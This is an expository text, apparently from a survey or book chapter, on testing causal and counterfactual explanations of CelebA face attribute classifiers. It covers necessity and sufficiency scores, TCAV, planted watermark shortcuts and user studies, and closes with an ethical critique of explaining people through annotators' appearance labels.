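For the Attractive classifier, Bjøru and colleagues used a larger graph, in which makeup influences whether a person appears to have a pointy nose and arched eyebrows. Among young women without makeup who were classified as not attractive, makeup was sufficient for "attractive" with probability 0.410 when these influences were included. The probability was 0.353 when the attributes were treated as independent, so that makeup changed no other attribute.

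The additional 0.057 comes mainly from the nose. Giving young women a pointy nose reversed the prediction with probability 0.350, while arching their eyebrows did so with probability only 0.034. However, Pointy Nose is one of CelebA's least reliable labels. Makeup can make a nose look narrower, but the company's annotators may also have tended to tick "pointy nose" for glamorous faces. In that case, the arrow reflects their labeling habits rather than the effect of makeup on a face.

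Other results for the same classifier raise doubts about the editor. The table shows how often a single edit turned "not attractive" into "attractive".

| Edit | Young women | Young men |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Big Nose | 0.574 | 0.147 |
| Add Pointy Nose | 0.350 | 0.306 |
| Add Smiling | 0.242 | 0.181 |
| Add Bushy Eyebrows | 0.177 | 0.109 |
| Add 5 o'Clock Shadow | 0.139 | 0.117 |
| Remove Arched Eyebrows | 0.085 | 0.214 |

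It is hard to believe that stubble makes one young woman in seven attractive to a classifier trained on CelebA. Nearly all the faces labelled as having stubble are men, so the editor was trained on almost no examples of stubble on women and has probably drawn something else. Bjøru and colleagues describe another fault that could contribute. Their editor learned Young as a yes/no attribute, so when it has to keep a face "young", it may make a person near the boundary look younger. The prediction can then change because the face looks younger, but the change is attributed to stubble. They assume that this effect is negligible in their examples. One could check this by passing each face through the editor with no attribute changed and counting how many predictions reverse.

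### When the structural equations are unknown

Labels and a graph are not enough to determine the structural equations. In the invented makeup case, suppose we know only the two averages, 0.50 with makeup and 0.35 without. The 1,000 faces could consist of 350 that are always classed as attractive, 500 that never are and 150 that are classed that way only with makeup, which gives a necessity of 0.30. With the same averages, makeup could instead help 500 faces, harm 350 and make no difference to the other 150, which gives a necessity of 1.

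This uncertainty disappears for a classifier, because one can run it on both versions of the same face. It remains for the influence of age on hair, because CelebA's labels show how common grey hair is among young women and among older women, but not which of the young women will go grey.

Bjøru and colleagues therefore also calculated the lowest and highest values possible under any set of equations consistent with the graph and the labels. For grey hair, this means allowing all sixteen rules instead of five.

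| Change | With the chosen equations | Interval over all equations | With independent attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing the woman described above | 0.121 | 0.121 to 0.138 | 0 |
| Ageing all young faces classed as young | 0.972 | 0.970 to 0.973 | 0.966 |
| Adding makeup to the young women | 0.410 | 0.401 to 0.442 | 0.353 |

These intervals are narrow, so the choice of equations hardly matters here. The makeup interval lies entirely above 0.353, so if the graph is correct, treating the attributes as independent understates the effect of makeup. However, Bjøru and colleagues warn that for rare combinations of attributes an interval can run from 0 to 1. Two models that both fit the data could then give opposite explanations of the same prediction, one with a value of 0 and the other with a value of 1.

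Such an interval takes the graph, the labels and the editor as given, so it is not a margin of error for the whole explanation. If the graph wrongly includes an effect of makeup on the label Pointy Nose, the true value may lie outside the interval.

### Can one intervene on sex or age?

All three measures require setting an attribute to a chosen value. It is clear what that would involve for Eyeglasses, but much less clear for Male, and statisticians and philosophers have argued about such cases for decades, mostly in connection with discrimination. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) reviews the dispute. One side accepts as causes only what an experimenter could assign to people, which excludes race and gender. The other, following Pearl, accepts any intervention that can be defined in a model, so the moon's pull counts as a cause of the tides even though nobody can move the moon.

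Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to the causal models themselves. A causal graph assumes modularity, meaning that one can change one arrow without changing the rest of the system. They compare sex with being Catholic. Attending Sunday Mass is part of what makes somebody a Catholic, but a graph in which being Catholic causes people to attend implies that all Catholics could give up Mass without changing what "Catholic" means or its other effects. Similarly, they argue, many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex means as a social status, so one cannot hold them fixed and vary sex alone. Applied to faces, the objection is that lipstick on a man does not mean what it means on a woman, so a picture of a man with lipstick would not test the effect of sex with lipstick held fixed.

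One reply is to study how decision-makers perceive a person's race or sex instead of the trait itself, as Greiner and Rubin (2011) recommend in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), which proposed a test of whether a prediction would be the same for a person of another group, similarly treats experiments that randomise the names on job applications as interventions on "race perception". Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reject this. They argue that people do not agree on what race is, so there is no single perception of it to change, and a researcher would first have to say which account of race the experiment assumes.

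Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, treat race as a collection of elements, some of which a researcher can change. Male and Young in CelebA closely resemble such bundles. Male covers the jaw, the beard, the hair and the absence of makeup, and Young covers skin, hair colour and more. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, objects that this view doesn't explain why experimenters choose the elements they do. A name on a job application is informative because it signals the applicant's race, not because the name is a part of race. He compares race with the authenticity of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but an experimenter can test whether authenticity affects the price by changing what buyers are told.

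Weinberger's account suits face classifiers better than it suits most social questions. A person's sex can influence an employer's decision in many ways, such as through the person's education, but it can influence a classifier's score only through the pixels. An edit therefore captures the whole effect on the score if it changes the pixels as a change of sex would have. The perception reply is also stronger here, because CelebA's Male label already records an annotator's impression.

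Which signals to change remains unsettled. For the invented classifier that responds only to lipstick, changing sex has no effect if the lipstick stays the same, and an effect of 0.78 if the lipstick changes too. Neither number is *the* effect of sex. Editing the beard, makeup and hair separately, as Denton and colleagues prefer, gives results that do not depend on how one defines a man.

(There is also a way to do without such surgery. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) uses "backtracking" counterfactuals, which leave the causal rules alone and ask what earlier circumstances would have had to be different. This avoids the assumption of modularity. For faces, it would let the lipstick change together with the sex, so it is suited to asking whom a classifier favours and less to asking which traits it responds to.)

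Bjøru and colleagues would accept that Young combines many physical signs of age, and argue that this is a reason to report total effects. If Young is the only attribute in the model, its entire effect on the picture counts as direct. If the model also contains grey hair and glasses, part of the effect passes through them. If it contained every physical sign of age, Young would have no direct effect left. Adding these attributes thus shrinks the direct effect but leaves the total effect unchanged. This is a good argument for someone who wants one stable number for age, but an auditor who wants to know whether grey hair or wrinkles made the difference still needs the separate effects.

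### Does Gender cause Smiling?

The graph for Attractive has an arrow from Gender to Smiling, and Bjøru and colleagues admit that one could object to it. They give two possible explanations for correlations between attributes. Society may expect women to smile more, so that women get into the habit, in which case the arrow is a fair summary of a longer causal chain. If the correlation instead comes from how the photographs were selected, the arrow should be removed. They adopt the first explanation for Smiling and Makeup and the second for the link between Gender and Young.

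Whether the graph includes an arrow from sex to smiling changes the explanation. Suppose a classifier labels every smiling face attractive and no others, and 50 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men smile. With the arrow, turning all the men into women would raise the share of them labelled attractive from 0.40 to 0.50, so sex has an effect of 0.10. Without the arrow, the change would not alter who smiles, so sex has no effect.

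The link may not be stable. Smiling is more common among women in CelebA, but Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) report in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* that men were more likely to smile in the face collections they examined, including the high-resolution version of CelebA. If the direction of a correlation depends on the choice of pictures and labelers, the correlation is a poor basis for a causal arrow.

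More photographs would not settle the matter, because images and their labels almost never determine what a face would have looked like with a different attribute, as Pan and Bareinboim (2024) prove in *Counterfactual Image Editing*. Adding the correct causal graph is still not enough. Someone has to supply the missing assumptions, and here a language model supplied some of them, which Bjøru and colleagues welcome as an easy source of expert knowledge. But a language model's answer about gender and smiling may be little more than common opinion, so readers of the explanation ought to know which arrows in the causal graph depend on it.

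### What else the editor changes

Even when the causal graph is right, the edited images have to match it. Pan and Bareinboim give the example of an editor that turns a woman into a man when it makes her older, because the older people in its training data were mostly men. An editor that ages faces but never greys their hair is also wrong. Pan and Bareinboim's approach lets a change in age affect the hair but not the sex.

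Bjøru and colleagues instead use a causal model to determine whether an older face should have grey hair, and the editor must then draw exactly the combination requested. Training helps the editor do this for listed attributes, because separate predictors check Young and Gray Hair in each picture, but it doesn't help with unlisted ones. If two traits go together in CelebA and the model includes only one of them, the editor may change both, and the explanation will attribute the effect to the one included. Bjøru and colleagues also trained the classifier, the editor and parts of the causal model on the same photographs, and they acknowledge that a bias common to all three could go unnoticed.

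Balakrishnan and colleagues tried to correct for unwanted changes by measuring them. At first, shortening the hair in their generated faces also made people look more masculine. They removed this side effect by making the hair direction in latent space perpendicular to the directions for the other attributes. They then had people rate every picture for sex, age, skin colour, hair length, facial hair, makeup, smiling and realism. If the raters saw a man in a face that the generator was supposed to make female, the face counted as male. After removing unrealistic and ambiguous pictures, they kept 5,713 of 8,000.

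The precaution changed their conclusions about two gender classifiers, one of which they had trained on CelebA. On photographs of members of parliament, both made the most errors on darker-skinned women. On the generated faces, skin tone made no consistent difference among people of the same sex with similar hair, but short hair raised the error rate for women. Hardly any light-skinned women in the parliamentary photographs had short hair, so comparing real faces could not have separated the effect of skin tone from that of hair length.

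The half a million ratings cost about 6,200 dollars, a small sum for an audit. They cover only the traits raters were asked about, and Balakrishnan and colleagues later noticed that earrings may also have mattered. Their statistical correction must leave out any trait that the edited attribute influences, because including it would hide part of that attribute's effect. Deciding which traits to leave out again requires a causal graph, or at least assumptions about one.

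### Causes of the prediction and causes of the trait

Grey hair can cause a classifier to answer "old", but it does not make a person old. Age causes grey hair, the hair affects the pixels, and the pixels cause the prediction. Dyeing someone's hair grey changes the pixels and the prediction but not the person's age. Bjøru and colleagues therefore distinguish the prediction ŷ from the trait y, and their causal model contains both Young and the classifier's prediction of it. Without this distinction, a reader might take the figure of 0.580 for men as a finding about how men age.

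With the Attractive label, makeup's effect on the classifier is easier to confuse with its effect on the annotators, because the classifier learned from the annotators' labels and makeup may have influenced both. Editing a picture and running the classifier on it measures only the effect on the classifier.

The makeup figures also show that an explanation of a classifier can depend on facts about the world. The 0.353 measures how the classifier responds when the editor changes only the makeup on a face, assuming the editor works as intended. The 0.410 also includes an estimate of how often makeup changes the apparent shape of a nose or an eyebrow. If fashions changed so that makeup no longer affected how noses look, the 0.410 would no longer hold, even if the network's weights stayed the same. If the causal arrows are right, the larger figure is the one a woman needs to learn how makeup would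 affect her prediction, while the smaller one is a better starting point for an engineer who wants to know what the network has learned about makeup.

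## Testing whether an explanation is true of the classifier

An explanation of a face classifier is faithful if it correctly describes what the classifier responds to, and plausible if it sounds right to readers. An explanation can have either property without the other. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a classifier to predict the Smiling attribute from CelebA photographs with an added watermark. The watermark was bold on nearly all the smiling faces and faint on nearly all the others, and the classifier learned to use it. Most readers would have believed an explanation based on the shape of the mouth, though it would have been largely false, while the true explanation, that the classifier used the watermark, sounds wrong.

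Bjøru and colleagues note that people may find an explanation easier to understand when it confirms what they already believed. Choosing explanations by how well readers receive them therefore favours the expected answer. They add that a faithful explanation misleads just as badly if the reader misinterprets it. For example, a reader might take a high TCAV score to mean a large effect.

An additive explainer can come close to a classifier's accuracy while relying on different attributes, so imitating the classifier's answers does not prove that an explainer is faithful. More informative tests differ in how much the tester knows beforehand about the right explanation. Nobody knows it for an ordinary classifier, so testers can only compare methods with each other, but they know at least part of it when the classifier was built for the test.

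### Two methods that disagree about eyebrows

Bjøru and colleagues explained their classifier for the Attractive attribute using TCAV and their own sufficiency scores. TCAV counts the faces whose score would rise after a tiny step, while sufficiency counts the faces whose prediction would flip after a full edit. Both measures were applied to people the classifier had labelled not attractive, but the sufficiency scores cover only the young people in that group.

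| Change | Women: TCAV | Women: sufficiency | Men: TCAV | Men: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add Arched Eyebrows | 0.995 | 0.034 | 0.977 | 0.003 |
| Remove Arched Eyebrows | 0.011 | 0.085 | 0.011 | 0.214 |
| Add Bushy Eyebrows | 0.182 | 0.177 | 0.292 | 0.109 |
| Remove Bushy Eyebrows | 0.835 | 0.000 | 0.796 | 0.000 |
| Remove Big Nose | 0.745 | 0.574 | 0.714 | 0.147 |
| Add Pointy Nose | 0.660 | 0.350 | 0.646 | 0.306 |
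| Add Smiling | 0.642 | 0.242 | 0.588 | 0.181 |

Arching the eyebrows is the most helpful change for both sexes as measured by TCAV, but it has almost no effect as measured by sufficiency. Across all eleven changes tested on women, the rank correlation between the two measures is only about 0.06. It rises to 0.74 without the four eyebrow changes, so most of the disagreement comes from those changes.

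Both figures for adding arched eyebrows can be correct. Suppose the classifier labels 1,000 women as not attractive, giving 966 of them a score of 0.20 and the other 34 a score of 0.48. Suppose also that arching the eyebrows raises every score by 0.05. TCAV would give 1, because all the scores rise. Only the 34 would cross the 0.5 threshold, so sufficiency would be 0.034. A weak but nearly universal effect produces this pattern even if the concept direction and the edited pictures are perfect.

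Bjøru and colleagues suggest a different reason. The TCAV direction may also include traits that often occur with arched eyebrows, whereas the edit is supposed to change only the eyebrows. If makeup is one of those traits, TCAV measured something like the effect of a face wearing makeup.

The threshold cannot explain the second row of the table, so that row needs some such reason. Removing arched eyebrows turned 21.4 per cent of the young men "attractive", yet by TCAV a small step in that direction would raise the score of only about 1 per cent of the men. Either the classifier's response changes sign between a tiny step and a full edit, or the two methods changed different things. The editor could be at fault as easily as TCAV, since the editor sometimes makes people near the age boundary look younger. One way to check is to run the edited pictures through the network and measure how far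 the activations move along the eyebrow direction and along a makeup direction. If the edit barely moves them along the eyebrow direction, the two methods were not testing the same trait.

This disagreement shows that the two numbers cannot both be "the effect of arched eyebrows". Agreement would have been only weak evidence that the numbers were right, because both methods learned the attribute from the same labels and mostly the same photographs. They could have agreed just because they had learned the same labelling errors.

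### A classifier with a visible formula

Alipour and colleagues tested their necessity and sufficiency scores on a logistic regression, a classifier whose workings anyone can inspect. It multiplies each attribute score by a coefficient, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability of the label "attractive". The attribute scores came from a network trained on CelebA.

The results matched the coefficients in sign and rough size across 200 generated faces. Male, Mustache and Bald had negative coefficients, and increasing them often changed a face's label from "attractive" to "not attractive". Young and Heavy Makeup had high positive coefficients, and increasing them was the change most likely to reverse a "not attractive" label. A closer match isn't possible because coefficients and probabilities of necessity are on different scales.

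A stricter test would have compared the method's scores with the correct ones, which can be calculated from the formula. For example, if Heavy Makeup has a coefficient of 2 and a face has a total of −0.5, raising its makeup score from 0.1 to 0.9 adds 1.6 to the total and reverses the prediction. Repeating this calculation for each of the 200 faces would give the exact sufficiency of makeup.

The test is also partly circular, because the regression took its inputs from the same kind of attribute predictor that had guided the training of the image edits. Suppose the edit for Bald produced a man with a full head of hair and a faint pattern that the predictor misclassifies as baldness. The regression would receive a high score for Bald, its output would fall in line with its coefficient, and the method would pass. The test therefore cannot show whether the edited images contain the attributes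 named in the explanation, which is the main doubt when a classifier works from pixels.

The test can detect interference between the listed attributes. Suppose the regression gave Male a coefficient of zero and makeup a coefficient of 2. If the edit towards Male also lowered the makeup score by 0.5, the total would fall by 1, and the method would report an effect that does not exist. Including an attribute with a zero coefficient would make the test much more informative. Taking the regression's inputs from people's ratings of the edited faces would also do this, because it would remove the circularity.

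### A watermark on the smiling faces

Testing an explanation with a planted shortcut does not rely on the attribute predictor. The tester adds a mark that correlates with the target to the training photographs, trains a classifier, and checks whether the explanation identifies the mark. Delzer and Bender did this under deliberately hard conditions, with 800 photographs for training and 200 for validation. In the "symmetric" version of the smiling task, 98 per cent of the smiling faces had a mostly opaque watermark and 98 per cent of the others had a mostly transparent one. In the "asymmetric" version, 98 per cent of the smiling faces had the mostly transparent watermark, and the other faces were split evenly between the two.

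They also trained classifiers to separate blond people from others, with the label Male as the shortcut. This is a common benchmark because blond men are rare in CelebA. In the asymmetric version, half of the non-blond people were men, but only 2 per cent of the blond people were.

| Task | Accuracy in validation | Test accuracy, average of four groups | Test accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
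| Smiling, symmetric | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 77.5% | 59.4% | 1.0% |
| Blond, symmetric | 92.0% | 72.7% | 38.2% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 89.0% | 76.2% | 40.6% |

The four groups are the combinations of target and shortcut, such as smiling faces with a faint watermark. In the first row, the classifier seems excellent in validation, where the watermark is still correlated with the smile, but does no better than guessing once the two are independent. Performance fell less for the hair classifiers. Delzer and Bender attribute the difference to the complexity of the shortcut, since a network can learn the opacity of a mark far more easily than the mixture of traits that distinguishes men from women.

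Planting a correlation in the data does not guarantee that the classifier uses it, so a fair test has to measure how much it does. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) define a "spurious score" for this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They take pictures that lack the mark and that the classifier does not assign to the class associated with it, add the mark, and count how many move into that class. This is the probability of sufficiency again, but the edit is beyond dispute because software can paste a mark without changing the rest of the picture. They call a classifier spurious if the score exceeds 0.85 and normal if it is below 0.1 for every class and every mark. Nobody can paste gender onto a face this way, so the watermark is the better test of an explanation.

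Both kinds of explanation that Delzer and Bender illustrate reveal the watermark. Heat maps highlight the corner of the picture, and a search for the smallest change that turns "not smiling" into "smiling" darkened the watermark on one face and left the mouth unchanged. However, a person has to interpret these pictures. Delzer and Bender also tried to automate this step with Spectral Relevance Analysis, which groups thousands of heat maps by similarity. Each group should represent one of the classifier's strategies.

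The automatic grouping mostly failed on faces. In the symmetric smiling task, it assigned 30 unsmiling faces to the group with an opaque watermark, but only a fifth of them belonged there. It gave no usable groups for the asymmetric smiling task or for either version of the hair colour task, where it often sorted the photographs by background colour. Most of the usable groups came from boundaries that the researchers drew by hand, after much tuning and knowing what they were looking for. They doubt that someone without that knowledge could have obtained the same results. The test was severe because each rare group had only ten faces, but an auditor of a real classifier may well have just as few.

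### False alarms

A method that always attributed the decision to the watermark would pass the test described so far, so one also has to run the method on a classifier that ignores the watermark. Adebayo and colleagues did this with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, adding a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images. They scored how closely each heat map matched an ideal map showing only the mark, with 1 meaning identical.

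For the hand X-ray classifier that relied on the tag, the similarity was between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method, but it was still between 0.46 and 0.61 for a classifier that did not. On dogs, the simplest heat-map method matched the ideal map slightly better for the classifier that ignored the tag (0.76) than for the one that used it (0.71). A bright patch over a conspicuous object is therefore poor evidence that the object affected the prediction. TCAV raised fewer false alarms, but it had trouble detecting the blurred background even when the researchers tested for it specifically.

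*Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (Tong and Kagal, 2020) had earlier reported the same weakness. Explanations tended to indicate bias for relatively unbiased classifiers as well as biased ones, which made it difficult to estimate how biased a classifier was.

*Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (2021) gives a corresponding test for counterfactual images. It uses two classifiers of Smiling, one trained on a selection of CelebA in which the men smile and the women do not, and one without this bias. A separate network, trained on other photographs to recognise gender, is used to count how often an edit meant to reverse "smiling" also changes the person's gender. The count should be high for the biased classifier and low for the other. The exact figure to expect for the biased classifier is hard to set because it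 depends on how much that classifier really uses gender, and the paper criticises an earlier version of the test for assuming that a biased classifier always uses it. A high count for both classifiers would suggest that the image editor is causing the change.

### Lipstick and the gender classifier

Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024), in *FaceX*, planted shortcuts that are ordinary attributes of a face. They selected CelebA photographs so that, for example, 99 per cent of the women wore lipstick and 99 per cent of the men did not, and trained a gender classifier on them. FaceX is their method for summarising such a classifier. It draws a Grad-CAM heat map for every test photograph, divides the face into 19 regions and accessories, and computes for each region

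average heat = total heat inside the region / number of pixels in the region

It then averages the result over all the photographs that show the region and displays the average on a drawing of a face. It also shows the small patches of real photographs with the most heat, to indicate what in the region mattered. For the classifier trained on the lipstick selection, the lips ranked first and the patches showed painted lips. Single heat maps were much less clear, since only some of them highlighted the mouth.

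Across twelve combinations of target and planted attribute, the planted attribute's region ranked 2.25 out of 19 on average and came first in six. The worst results were for gender classifiers, where the eyeglasses region ranked sixth and the earrings region fifth. When Sarridis and colleagues planted two attributes at once, the higher-ranked region had an average rank of 1.25 and the other 6.67.

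When an explanation ranks a planted attribute low, the explanation may be wrong, or the classifier may not rely on that attribute. In the earrings case, the most active region was the lips, and women with earrings also tend to wear lipstick. If the classifier relied on lipstick because it was easier to learn, FaceX's low rank for earrings was correct. Sarridis and colleagues acknowledge that they had no solid ground truth and assumed that a biased classifier would attend most to the planted region. A spurious score like the one used for watermarks would have helped here, at least for glasses, which an image editor can add fairly cleanly.

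A further weakness of the lipstick result is that FaceX also ranked the lips first for a gender classifier trained on CelebA without any planted bias, so the top rank does not distinguish the planted case from the ordinary one. The ranking may still be correct, because lipstick and sex are so closely linked in CelebA that lipstick helps an ordinary classifier predict gender. The lips ranked only thirteenth for a classifier trained on FairFace, a dataset balanced by gender and race, which is better evidence that the ranking depends on the classifier and does not merely favour lips.

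Hair ranked eighteenth for the ordinary CelebA classifier, which is surprising for a classifier that judges gender. Dividing by the number of pixels probably contributes to the low rank. A patch of heat can cover the lips completely but only a small part of long hair, so large regions tend to get low averages even when part of them matters.

### Repairing the classifier as a test

If an explanation correctly names a shortcut, removing that shortcut should improve the classifier's predictions for the people on whom the shortcut fails. Delzer and Bender compared several ways of removing shortcuts, and Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation succeeded most consistently. This method generates four edits of each photograph, each meant to reverse the prediction, and shows them to a "teacher". If the teacher finds that an edit changed the prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling" without adding a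 smile, the method adds the edited picture to the training data with the original label. It then trains the classifier's last layer on the enlarged set.

In the asymmetric smiling task, this raised the accuracy for the worst group from 1.0 to 84.4 per cent. In the asymmetric hair task, it rose from 40.6 to 67.9 per cent, or from 67 to 112 correct among the 165 people in the smallest test group. Edits to irrelevant details are unlikely to have helped this much, so many of the edits must have changed what the classifier relied on. But part of the gain may come from having more photographs and from what the teacher, a network standing in for a human expert, had learned from balanced data. Adding the same number of random edits, labelled by the same teacher, would separate these effects.

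Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, include a control of this kind. Their method, published in May 2026, looks for shortcuts without any attribute labels. It needs only the finished classifier and a set of photographs labelled with the target:

1. Cut the photographs into patches and record the network's activations for each. Break these down into ten recurring patterns, which can be present in different amounts but never in negative ones.
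2. Take the photographs that the classifier gets wrong. For each, compute how the activations would have to change to correct the error.
3. Count how often this correction switches a pattern on in faces that the classifier wrongly left out of the class, and how often it switches the pattern off in faces that it wrongly included. The average of the two rates is the pattern's bias score.

A blond man whom the classifier calls "not blond" already has blond hair, so if the correction has to add something, it probably adds a trait that usually goes with blond hair. A pattern that the correction switches on for 70 per cent of the missed faces and off for 50 per cent of the wrongly included ones, for example, scores 0.60. Vitry and colleagues treat any score above 0.55 as a sign of bias. That threshold came from experiments on other datasets, mainly photographs of birds where the background is the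 shortcut.

A 50-layer ResNet trained on a selection of CelebA in which hair colour and gender had a correlation of 0.95 was right about 95.3 per cent of all test photographs, but only 43.4 per cent of those in the worst group, blond men. The test set contains 180 photographs of blond men and 9,767 of women who are not blond, so errors on blond men barely affect overall accuracy. Suppressing the suspicious patterns raised the worst group's accuracy to 53.8 per cent, a gain of about 19 photographs, with almost no loss in overall accuracy.

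As a control, Vitry and colleagues suppressed the same number of patterns at random. The worst group's accuracy then averaged 45.4 per cent, plus or minus 17.9 points, over ten runs, which is close to the original figure. With so much variation, this result is consistent with an effect specific to the chosen patterns, as they say, but also with no such effect. The evidence is much stronger on the bird images, where suppressing the chosen patterns raised the worst group's accuracy from 45.9 to 63.8 per cent, while the control stayed at 43.7 plus or minus 8.5.

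The suspicious patterns for hair colour corresponded only weakly to the label Male. Their average correlation with it was 0.163, compared with 0.124 for the other patterns, and none exceeded 0.4. The patches showed features such as long hair, lips, eye makeup and dark backgrounds. It seems more likely that "gender" was never a good description of what the classifier used than that the method failed to find the known bias. The benchmark records a correlation in the photographs, which a network can exploit through hair length without representing gender. An explanation based on hair length would then be more faithful than the expected answer, but would score worse on the benchmark.

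### Whether people notice the bias

None of these tests involves the people who read the explanations. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to assess dog-breed classifiers using explanations. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some classifiers relied on a planted shortcut, and only some participants were warned that shortcuts were possible. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

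| Classifier and participants | Heat map | TCAV | Influential training pictures | Predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, no warning | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Sound, with warning | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Shortcut, no warning | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Shortcut, with warning | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, none of the explanations led people to reject the classifier with the shortcut. People who saw explanations were a little more cautious than those who saw only the predictions, but their median rating of 3 meant they were undecided. With a warning, only the TCAV group rejected it. This fits how TCAV works, since it scores only the concepts that someone has thought to test. The warning also made the TCAV group less willing to recommend the sound classifier, so part of its effect may have been general suspicion.

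Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, asked 240 people to identify which attributes were relevant to a classifier. The researchers generated artificial pictures so that they could bias individual attributes and calculate how much each one mattered to the classifier. A baseline group only compared pictures with the classifier's predictions for them. This group did better than people given concept-based explanations. People shown counterfactual images did about as well as the baseline group overall, and identified some attributes more accurately.

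*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) found only a few user tests of counterfactual explanations for pictures. In one experiment it reviews, typical examples improved people's understanding of the system when it had made a mistake, but counterfactual comparisons did not. None of this evidence comes from classifiers of CelebA attributes, and the methods date from 2022 or earlier. Better pictures might help people more, but they might also make a wrong explanation more convincing, which is a reason to score participants on whether they identify the right attribute and not on how satisfied they are. For faces, the baseline used by Sixt's team is easy to reproduce by showing people rows of photographs sorted by the classifier's score. An elaborate explanation should outperform this baseline before anyone relies on it.

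### Checking one explanation

Suppose that, according to an explanation of a classifier of Attractive, adding lipstick would change the classifier's output from "not attractive" to "attractive" for 20 per cent of the women without it. The following steps check whether this is true.

1. **Audit the labels.** Have two people relabel a few hundred photographs marked "yes" for Wearing Lipstick and as many marked "no", separately for women and men, and report how often they disagree with each other as well as with CelebA. With 200 photographs on each side, a measured error rate of 10 per cent has a margin of about four points either way. An attribute on which the two people cannot agree should not appear in the explanation under its usual name.

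2. **Measure the attribute predictor.** Report what share of real lipstick it finds and what share of its "yes" answers are right, because overall accuracy hides failures on rare combinations such as men with lipstick. If the same predictor trained the image editor, use a second one, trained separately, or human raters to decide whether the edited faces wear lipstick.

3. **Check what else the edit changed.** Pass each face through the editor with no attribute changed, and use the result as the starting point for the comparison. Then show people the two pictures without telling them which attribute the edit was for, and ask what differs. If many answer "she looks younger", the 20 per cent belongs to lipstick and apparent age together. State how many edits failed and were left out.

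4. **Test the method on a planted shortcut.** Train one copy of the classifier on photographs with a mark that goes with the target, and another on photographs where the mark is random. Paste the mark onto new faces to confirm that only the first copy responds to it. Then have somebody who does not know which copy is which run the explanation method on both. It should report the mark for the first copy and nothing for the second. Repeat this with an attribute such as eyeglasses, since a method that can find a watermark may still miss something that is part of the face.

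5. **Report the counts and the uncertainty.** Give the number of faces behind every percentage, for each subgroup, and repeat the analysis with different training runs and samples. Bjøru and colleagues give such counts for grey hair, where the group of women with glasses had only fifteen faces. Had the edit reversed none of those fifteen predictions, the true rate could still have been as high as 18 per cent, and a bare "0.000" in a table would have concealed it.

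## The harm in explaining people by appearance labels

An explanation can be faithful to the classifier and still wrong the person in the photograph. Suppose a classifier of Attractive predicts "not attractive" for a woman, and an accurate explanation traces the prediction to her big nose. She reads this as a fact about her face, although nobody measured her nose. The label is a network's estimate, learned from workers at a labelling company who decided which celebrities had big noses.

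### From an annotator's opinion to a reason

The main argument against such explanations runs as follows:

1. CelebA's labels record the judgements of annotators whom nobody outside the project can name or question.
2. An explanation that uses the labels presents those judgements as traits of the person ("because of a big nose").
3. Readers take the traits as reasons for the prediction.
4. The explanation therefore lends the prediction an authority that neither the annotators nor the classifier has earned.

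The first premise matters more for some attributes than for others. Who labeled the face matters little for glasses, which anyone can check, but it matters a great deal for Big Nose, where two people disagreed about more than a quarter of the faces. When the target is Attractive, both the claim that the nose is big and the claim that the face is not attractive are opinions, and joining them with "because" makes the first look like evidence for the second.

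Published explanations support the second premise, which concerns wording. For example, Luss and colleagues called a face "more oval" because an unreliable predictor had scored it that way.

The third premise is the doubtful one, because "reason" has two meanings. A frayed cable can explain a lift's fall without justifying it. The argument assumes that readers will mistake a reason that explains the prediction for one that supports it. There is some evidence that people do this. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. But in the study by Adebayo and colleagues, explanations made participants slightly warier of a faulty classifier. The first study used reviews and law-school admission questions, and the second used pictures of dogs. Neither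 involved judgements of people, so the premise is plausible but unproved for faces.

### Does the explanation describe only the model?

A defender of attribute explanations will reply that these explanations describe the model and make no claim about the person. "Explaining in Style", which introduced StylEx, says the same of its own method. If a model lowers its score for big noses, the fault lies with the model, and it is better to know about it.

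This reply leaves out what "because" implies. "They cancelled the match because it rained" can be true only if it rained, and "the model scored her lower because she is chubby" can be true only if she is chubby. The second sentence is therefore a claim about the woman as well as the model. The evidence supports only a clumsier sentence, which doesn't imply that she is chubby: "the model scored her lower because an attribute predictor gave her a high score for the label Chubby".

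How well the reply works depends on the attribute. Attractive has no right answer, so a classifier for it can only predict how CelebA's annotators would have labeled a face. If the explanation is worded that way, it does describe only the model, and few people would take it as information about themselves.

The label Chubby is harder to defend. It is an opinion about a person's body, and many readers already think less of fat people, so they can easily read "because she is chubby" as a justification for the model's output. Saying that the explanation describes the model does not prevent this, because readers who share the model's prejudice will not recognize it as prejudice.

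Pale Skin works the other way. An auditor who finds that darker skin lowers a score has learned something important about the model, and leaving it out to spare people's feelings would protect the model. Most readers would also take such an explanation as an accusation and not as a justification. The argument from authority therefore applies most strongly to prejudices that readers share without noticing. (The label itself is a poor one for this purpose. A "no" covers everyone from slightly tanned to black, and a bright flash may be enough for a "yes".)

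An explanation that uses CelebA's Male label describes a person's sex based on a stranger's impression. If that impression is wrong, the explanation misdescribes the person, even when it is right about the model.

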